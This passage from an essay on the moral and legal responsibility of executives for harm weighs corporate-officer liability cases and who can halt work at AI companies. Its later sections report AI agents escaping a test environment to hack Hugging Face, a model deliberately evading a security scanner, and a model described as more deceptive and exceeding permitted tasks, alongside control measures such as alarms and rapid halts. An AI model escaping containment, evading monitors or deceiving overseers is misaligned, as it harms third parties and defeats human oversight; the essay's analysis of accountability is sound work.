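Lagnado and colleagues tested this idea with 40 people recruited online. Participants first rated how critical a player was for her team before anybody had played, then saw the results of various games and rated how responsible she was. They held her more responsible when her role had been more important beforehand and when she was closer to being decisive. In games with the same rules, her average rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change to make her decisive, and 58 when only one would. In two games where she was decisive, it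 was 82 and 90. In two other games she was equally far from being decisive, but people gave her 66 in the game where her role had been more important beforehand and 25 in the other.

Overall, a player's distance from being decisive correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings. When Lagnado and colleagues combined it with a simple measure of how important the player was beforehand, the correlation rose to 0.90. These results suggest that people would hold the chief executive more responsible than an ordinary researcher, since the run couldn't have gone ahead without her and she was decisive.

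The findings may not apply here, though, because Lagnado and colleagues did not test groups in which some members give orders to others. The players were also trying to win, and those who failed had only been slow to click on a dot, whereas the chief executive and the researchers succeeded at what they were trying to do and the result was harmful.

This second difference may matter a good deal. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that when people judge how critical someone is, they consider her chances of being decisive for the group's success and ignore her chances of being decisive for its failure. The chief executive was indispensable if success means completing the run, but if it means preventing the harm, she was only one of several people who could have achieved it, because the head of research or four ordinary researchers could also have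 stopped the run. People might therefore think her less important if they regarded the eleven as a group who should have prevented a disaster, though seeing the group that way wouldn't make her deserve less blame.

### Whether power adds anything to causal share

A head count is a poor measure of causal share because it leaves out the chief executive's power to stop the run alone, and that power makes her more blameworthy than her share on a head count would suggest. The other two measures include this power, which is the only reason she scores higher than an ordinary researcher on either of them. Starting with her 36% and then adding blame for her power to halt the run would count that power twice.

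Powers that people never use are a less clear case. Suppose again that she knew about a flaw in a rival's system and said nothing, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. Mumford and Anjum think that someone who does nothing causes nothing. On their view, her causal share of the harm is zero, so any blame she deserves for it exceeds her share. Chockler and Halpern's measure can treat her silence as a cause, and she would then score 1 because speaking up would have prevented the harm. So people who agree about what she did and how much she is to blame could still disagree about whether her blame exceeds her causal share, because they disagree about whether failing to act can cause something.

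If failures to act count, a great many people were decisive. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with a council election in Walton, Kentucky, in which Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied on 669 votes each. McDonald's wife had called him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, so her failure to cast it was decisive, but he didn't blame her.

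The shipping billionaire could have paid four researchers to resign, and her failure to do so was as decisive as the chief executive's signature, so both would score 1. But most people would blame the chief executive far more, because it was her company and her job to decide. None of these measures of causal share includes the chief executive's duty to stop the run.

The chief executive and the head of research have equal causal shares on both measures once we include the three followers, and both had read the warnings. Even if the head of research also knew that her colleagues would follow her, the chief executive still seems more blameworthy, because the decision was formally hers and refusing would have been easier for her.

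So the chief executive can deserve more blame than someone with the same causal share. The extra blame comes from her duty and from how easily she could have carried it out, both of which her power helps to explain. However, these causal shares are shares in causing the run to go ahead, and her share in causing the harm itself could be smaller if a rival would have caused it anyway.

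## Laws that hold managers liable for harm they could have prevented

Under American food and drug law, a manager can commit a crime by failing to prevent a violation she had the authority to prevent, even if she knew nothing about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Courts have applied it since the 1940s, so their decisions provide some evidence of whether a rule that ties liability to power is workable and fair.

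### Drugs in Buffalo and rodents in Baltimore

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the offence did not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" and that everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty.

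One of Frankfurter's reasons resembles Wenar's least-cost principle. Customers can't test their own medicine, so Congress put the risk on people who at least had the opportunity to find out what they were selling. Another reason was that, according to a congressional committee, some manufacturers had treated penalties as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". A company's president can't pass a prison term on to customers the way the company can pass on a fine.

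Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to convict managers who knew nothing and took no part. Frankfurter thought it would be treacherous to define which employees have a responsible share, so he left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. This gave managers very little idea of what they had to do to avoid conviction.

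The Supreme Court offered a clearer test in 1975. John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors came back in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated.

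Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial. He said he had given the job to dependable people and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he agreed that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

An appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial judge hadn't told the jury to look for any wrongful action by Park. The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote in *United States v. Park* (1975) that the government makes its initial case by showing that a manager's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Burger admitted that this demands a great deal of foresight, but he thought the public could expect it of people who voluntarily take charge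 of businesses that affect everyone's health.

A manager can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Burger gave little weight to the size of Park's company, writing that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it didn't follow that a chief executive couldn't keep rodents out of 16 warehouses.

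Suppose the invented AI company's training run had broken a statute that worked the same way. The chief executive would meet Burger's test, since she could have withheld her approval. The head of research probably would not, because she could influence three colleagues but had no authority to cancel anything. An engineer who knew the right passwords probably would not either. The test measures formal authority, which a prosecutor can often prove from a company's rules, and largely leaves out the other kinds of power.

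The doctrine also applies only where a statute already forbids something. Burger held that the duty comes from the manager's authority and the statute together, so the doctrine doesn't support Singer's view that the ability to prevent harm is enough. It is closer to Sorell's view that power is a means of carrying out a duty that has some other source.

### Stewart's dissent

Justice Potter Stewart dissented in *Park* although he accepted much of the majority's reasoning. He read the majority opinion as requiring the prosecution to show that Park had been careless. But the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", without explaining what that meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling the jury to find Park guilty if they decided that he was guilty. The fines were small, but the same conviction could have brought a year in prison, and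 a second offence up to three years.

I think this is a good objection. Park may well have been careless, because he knew from the Philadelphia letter that his arrangements could fail, and nearly all the same people were in charge of sanitation in Baltimore. He could have sent someone to check. But the jury could have convicted him without asking what he should have done differently, which most of us would ask before blaming him.

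### Prison for two egg producers

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the company's hens and buildings had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant that had bought them, and the result was negative. In 2010, contaminated eggs made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill. Inspectors later found dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

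The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. They said they hadn't known that the eggs were contaminated, but agreed that they had enough authority to detect the problem and stop the sales. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, business groups argued in a brief to the appeals court that the Constitution doesn't allow imprisonment for a strict liability offence, meaning one that requires no proof of fault. The court upheld the prison sentences in 2016. Judge Diana Murphy wrote in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. She found them negligent because they knew or should have known that the eggs needed more testing. Judge Beam,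 dissenting in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, thought the statute should require knowledge of the violation.

*Execs' Prison Terms Spark Legal, Food Industry Debate* (Sellers, 2016) quotes a critic who found it scary that a manager could go to prison for an employee's actions. The court rejected the legal theory this describes, and the description doesn't fit the DeCosters well either. The trial judge had found that they ignored positive tests and knew that employees had bribed inspectors, and he concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive". The law didn't require fault for a conviction, but evidence of fault strongly influenced the sentence.

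Murphy also explained why the conviction could stand without proof that the DeCosters knew about the contamination. Courts allow this for offences against public health if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction doesn't gravely damage the offender's reputation. She counted a maximum of one year in prison as relatively small, though many people would disagree. The principle is sensible, because an innocent person has more reason to complain about a harsher punishment.

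Prosecutors still use the doctrine. In 2020, Shaun Thaxter, a former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, received six months in prison after his company gave a state health programme misleading information about the safety of an opioid treatment around children. In 2023, Paul Kruse, a former head of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over a listeria outbreak and paid $100,000. But such cases are uncommon. The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *Under U.S. v. Park*, calls the decision "seldom used". A 2025 executive order also discourages federal prosecutors from bringing criminal charges for regulatory offences that don't require a guilty mind.

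It is therefore hard to tell how much the doctrine changes what managers do. A rare prosecution might still frighten thousands of executives into checking their warehouses, or those executives might reasonably conclude that they will never be prosecuted.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain adopted a different rule for bankers after the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission had concluded that top bankers escaped punishment by claiming ignorance or hiding behind committee decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. Britain extended the regime to most other financial firms in 2019.

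These statements largely deal with the problem that Frankfurter thought too treacherous to solve. If a bank's computer systems fail, the regulator can look up who was in charge of them instead of working it out from thousands of emails. An AI company could keep a similar record of who may approve a training run, who may stop one, and who has to read the safety tests.

When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred. The regulator must show that the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The original 2013 legislation would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect.

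To decide whether a manager acted reasonably in the circumstances, the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, considers what she knew or should have known, how quickly she acted, and whether she monitored the work she had delegated. It compares her with a competent person in the same job at the time, without using hindsight. Under these rules, a bank manager in Park's position could have defended himself by showing that he had chosen good people and checked their work, without having to show that he was powerless.

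Britain can also prosecute a senior manager for taking a decision that causes a bank to fail, or for not taking steps that could have prevented the decision. The prosecution must show that she knew the decision might cause the failure, and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

| | What the authorities must prove about the manager | Must she have known of the danger? | Most severe penalty |
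|---|---|---|---|
| American responsible corporate officer doctrine | She had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to | No | One year in prison for a first offence |
| British duty of senior managers | She was responsible for that part of the business and did not take reasonable steps | No, but what she should have known matters | A fine or a ban |
| British offence of causing a bank to fail | She took the decision or failed to prevent it, and her conduct fell far below the expected standard | Yes | Seven years in prison |

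The British duty comes closest to ordinary moral blame, because it takes account of what the manager could have known and what she did. In Britain, the authorities also have to prove more before they can send someone to prison. The American doctrine is unusual in allowing prison for a manager who may not have known anything was wrong.

The regulators have fined few senior managers. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. The case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, is more like Park's because it concerned a failure to prevent harm. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, fined Abarca £81,620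 for not doing enough to make sure the contractor running the system was ready for the move.

The same authority published an evaluation of the regime in 2020, in which about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime was having a good effect on how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a bank would not want to tell its own regulator that the rules had made no difference. Firms can also improve their paperwork without improving their decisions, because a manager who fears a fine may spend her time collecting proof that she was careful.

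### The law for AI executives

No comparable law makes the heads of American AI companies personally liable for failing to prevent harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

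The penalties in both laws fall on the developer. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is valued at more than $850 billion, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company. A $1 million fine for a company of that size is like a fine of about $1 for someone with $850,000. The worry that a fine works as a licence fee seems at least as serious here as it was for drug companies in 1943, though an executive may care more about the bad publicity than the money.

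Two bills in Congress, neither of which is law, would go much further. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, anyone who built artificial superintelligence could go to prison for as long as 20 years, and companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal watchdog was in place (Ganglani, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

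The reasoning in the egg case depended on the penalty being small, so it couldn't justify a prison term of 20 years. A fair law with a sentence that long would have to require proof that the executive knew what she was doing. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, makes a similar proposal, that executives should face personal consequences if they knowingly put the public at risk. An executive who deliberately avoided learning about the risk might then escape liability, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

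### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Under ordinary American law, executives can be liable for wrongs they personally commit or direct, though not merely because they run the company. Florida relied on this principle when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and helped people plan mass shootings, and that OpenAI knew of the danger but marketed ChatGPT as safe. The state asks the court to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release.

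These allegations are about what Altman did as well as what he could have prevented, so if Florida can prove them, it won't need a doctrine like the one in *Park*. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) calls naming the chief executive an unusual escalation and says the claim will likely face real legal obstacles. The Florida Attorney General says state prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a man who shot people at Florida State University.

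The states that sued in the autumn of 2026 took different approaches:

- **Eight states, 14 October.** Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe them as suits against OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. In the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the company responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.
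- **Texas, 23 October.** The state sued both OpenAI and Altman, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. The suit relies on consumer protection law, and Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, says that it accuses them of deceptive marketing and of failing to protect young users.
- **California, 16 November.** The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's foundation and its main company. It also lists a hundred unnamed defendants, which is a common way for Californian lawyers to leave room for adding people or companies later. It doesn't name Altman or any researcher.

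The choice of defendants may depend as much on legal tactics and politics as on blame. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, brought the Texas suit while running for the Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, who competes with Altman in AI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. This makes Frankfurter's trust in prosecutors' good sense look rather optimistic, though it doesn't show that the claims are false. Clear rules about who is liable would leave less to prosecutors' discretion.

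California's case is the most useful for thinking about the power to prevent harm, because it concerns an incident inside a developer's own operations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

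OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This would be a good reply if it meant that nobody yet knows how to test such models safely, but OpenAI might still have been able to delay the tests until somebody did. Under the *Park* test, an executive with the authority to delay them could hardly claim she was powerless to prevent the harm. But even if California proves everything in its complaint, it won't have shown that any particular person at OpenAI is to blame.

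### Legal liability and moral blame

Like moral critics, courts usually accept that people shouldn't be held responsible for failing to do what they couldn't do. The man who couldn't have saved a drowning child because of the sharks would have had the defence that he was powerless. But under *Park*, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the manager had the knowledge that blame requires, or even that he should have had it. Suppose the FDA had never written to Park about Philadelphia, and his staff had hidden the rodents in Baltimore from him. A court might still have convicted him if he had the authority to prevent the problem, but it would be hard to say that he deserved much blame.

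Legislators can have good reasons for such a rule. Guilty knowledge is very hard to prove in a large company, and an executive who can avoid liability by not knowing has a reason not to find out. In the egg case, Murphy cited an earlier court's view that requiring proof of knowledge might make the food law impossible to enforce. These are reasons to punish some people who may not deserve it so that fewer customers get ill, but they don't show that those people deserve it.

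The law can also be too lenient. The head of research in the invented company would probably escape liability under *Park*, but she may be much more to blame than a chief executive deceived by her own staff. A rule based on job titles will miss some people with real power, though it is easier to apply than one based on influence, and executives can see in advance that it covers them.

Such a rule would also be harder to write for AI than for food. Everyone agrees that a food warehouse should have no rodents, and an inspector can check for them. Developers and regulators still disagree about what makes a training run too dangerous to approve, so if a law punished executives for failing to prevent "unsafe" runs, they wouldn't know which runs it covered. A narrower law could require them to stop a run when a specified test failed or their monitoring broke down. Executives would then know what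 they had to prevent, and prosecutors would have a specific failure to prove.

The relevant power in *Park* is also power over conditions in the manager's own company. Park was legally responsible for the state of his company's warehouses whether or not cleaning them would have made the public any safer, so he could not have defended himself by arguing that shoppers would otherwise have bought contaminated food from another chain.

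## Who is able to halt work at an AI company

A court could look at Acme Markets' rules to find out what authority John Park had. An AI company's rules are a less reliable guide, because in 2023 OpenAI's employees undid a decision that its board was entitled to make.

Halting work can also mean stopping a model's release, its use by staff, or its training. A company can keep a model from the public while its staff use it every day, or take it away from staff while continuing to train it. Holding back a release stops customers from misusing a model, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked it in July 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

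### Who controls the votes

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, and whoever controls the shareholders' votes can usually replace the board. At Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each. These give them about half of all the votes, which in practice lets them decide who sits on the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can cancel a project there, but Alphabet's chief executive could tell him to restart it, and a board loyal to the founders could dismiss either of them.

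Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and has about 60% of the shareholder votes. If he cancelled a training run, other investors could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't remove him. So if he approved a dangerous run, he couldn't say that he would otherwise have lost his job, as another chief executive might.

Anthropic tried to weaken investors' control over decisions to halt work. In 2023, it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect a majority of its directors. A chief executive who halted profitable work would then answer mainly to directors not chosen by investors. But under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so a chief executive who cost investors too much money could still lose this protection.

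### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The directors' main duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The four also removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board, and he resigned as president the same day.

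By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

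The employees had no authority over the board, but OpenAI could do very little without them. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to lose money, since the company was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. The directors had explained so little that the staff had no strong reason to side with them.

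But the directors had not tried to stop a particular model. If they had kept Altman in his job, ordered a pause in one training run and published an alarming test result, the staff might well have accepted the pause. So the crisis is good evidence that a board may be unable to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that it can't halt work. It also shows how much influence a chief executive can have beyond his formal authority. More than 700 people were ready to follow Altman, compared with the three colleagues who would follow the head of research in the invented company.

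Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm finished reviewing the affair. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Before the change took effect, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged it in court, obtained promises about safety. On safety and security, the directors must put the mission ahead of the shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, which may include halting a release.

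This gives a specific committee the right to make a specific decision, which is a clearer power than any the 2023 board had except its power to dismiss people. But when the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so its supervision of the company was not very independent. Employees can also still threaten to leave together. They did this in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, but they could also do it to demand that the company stop work on a model they thought too dangerous.

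### What the safety frameworks allow

Many AI companies have published policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing group METR, lists conditions for halting development among their common features.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The work that must stop depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have strong enough safeguards while it develops the model, even if it never means to release it. According to The Next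 Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

OpenAI's leaders have the authority to stop training as well as releases, while the advisers can only make recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, covers European and Californian legal requirements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also revising the older framework.

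The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a dangerous model, and required them to inform the board and the Trust. The officer at that time was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder who was also chief science officer, so a senior researcher can have formal authority too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but its leaders are just as able to pause as they were before.

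Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews the evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, if the model has reached a specified level of dangerous capability. For some capabilities, the company also does this before using the model widely inside Google. Internal councils are responsible for this, which makes it harder for an outsider to work out who could have said no.

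A chief executive can halt work without any of these policies. The policies are meant to make it harder to proceed, and they do so only while the company follows them and doesn't rewrite them. They may matter more for blame, because if OpenAI's leaders reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and somebody gets hurt, the leaders can hardly claim they didn't know of the danger.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

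After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, although smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026).

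On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. Some training of Astra continued under the new requirements.

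OpenAI, by its own account, has also halted internal use of a new model, which was designed to work on its own for long periods. The model had taken a series of steps to get round a security scanner, and its written reasoning made clear that this was their purpose. The company rebuilt the safeguards around the model.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest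 model over security concerns*, says that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

This decision stopped one release but did not stop OpenAI from developing similar models. About seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI treats research, internal use and release as separate stages with their own safeguards, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

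The halts were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman still kept his job. This makes it harder for him or the head of a similar company to argue that investors would never tolerate a pause, though it doesn't show that they would tolerate one lasting a year.

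In its statements, OpenAI mostly says that "we" paused something, so outsiders can't tell who made each decision. Under the framework, the decision belongs to the company's leadership, and it is hard to believe anyone could have kept the largest training run on hold for weeks against Altman's wishes. His power to halt that run therefore seems well established, although the published evidence is mainly about what the company did.

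Smaller halts don't need the chief executive. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a probable serious security breach, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An engineer on duty may therefore be better able to stop an escaping agent than a famous scientist at the same company. But her authority covers the activity that set off the alarm, and she can't decide whether the company should be training such a powerful model.

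Many employees would like more say in that larger decision. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to keep future models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It also said it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

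Mills's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree with them. Still, the report suggests that a good number of the people who build these models are arguing about decisions that others will make.

### When senior researchers changed a decision

A senior researcher who can't order a halt can still warn her employer, refuse to do her part, or resign. Some researchers who took these steps between 2023 and 2026 changed what their companies did, though others apparently had no effect.

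Scarce skills gave researchers less power to halt work than one might expect. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. His departure got a great deal of attention, but Google launched its Gemini models that December. A year after Hinton left, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, which then broke up the team they had led. The team had worked on how to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

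OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike resigned. The resignations may have contributed to this, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. In general, a researcher who resigns deprives a company of her skill but also, as Marin's argument implies, gives up much of her influence there. Resigning is therefore often a poor way to stop a project that colleagues are willing to finish.

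A seat on the board was not enough either. Sutskever had one at OpenAI in November 2023, which gave him more formal power over a chief executive than almost any other AI researcher has had. He voted to remove Sam Altman, and within days almost everyone he worked with had sided with Altman.

Having followers mattered a great deal in that case, but only because there were so many. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Three months later, Time reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the staff had signed, and another employer was ready to hire them. A company can ignore or replace 5% of its staff much more easily than 90%.

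Publicity worked best when the company had little to lose by giving in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had studied AI policy at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms that departing employees faced, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from those agreements and let them keep their shares. This made later warnings easier to give, but it didn't require OpenAI to delay any model.

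Stopping a launch was harder. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Members of the safety team felt pressure from the company to hurry, and OpenAI launched the model on time.

Researchers had more success when somebody with authority took up their concern. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them support a legal challenge to the company's plan to end the non-profit's control of its business. Other former employees signed a public letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May, after talking to both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The attorneys general might have been able to block the plan, which the former employees could not have done. The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra also came from researchers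 and reached a head of safety systems whose job was to judge whether the model met the company's standards.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He said this after widely shared warnings from former researchers, several resignations, and disclosures about what the company's agents had done. Any of these might have influenced him, so we can't safely give the researchers all the credit.

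OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had an effect without resigning. OpenAI quotes his call for "extreme caution" in a policy paper that also allows for slowing or stopping development. Altman publicly called his proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day the company announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A scientist with this much access can influence the rules for future training as well as what happens to one model. But Pachocki could not have ignored Altman the way Altman could have ignored him.

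In early October, OpenAI dismissed three other researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the three also argued that the dismissals would frighten other safety workers into silence.

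It isn't clear from outside who is right, but the effect on other researchers doesn't depend entirely on that. A researcher who believes the company dismisses critics will expect to sacrifice a lot by speaking up, which gives her a better excuse for keeping quiet. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until there was independent oversight. Their letter could draw attention to the matter, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

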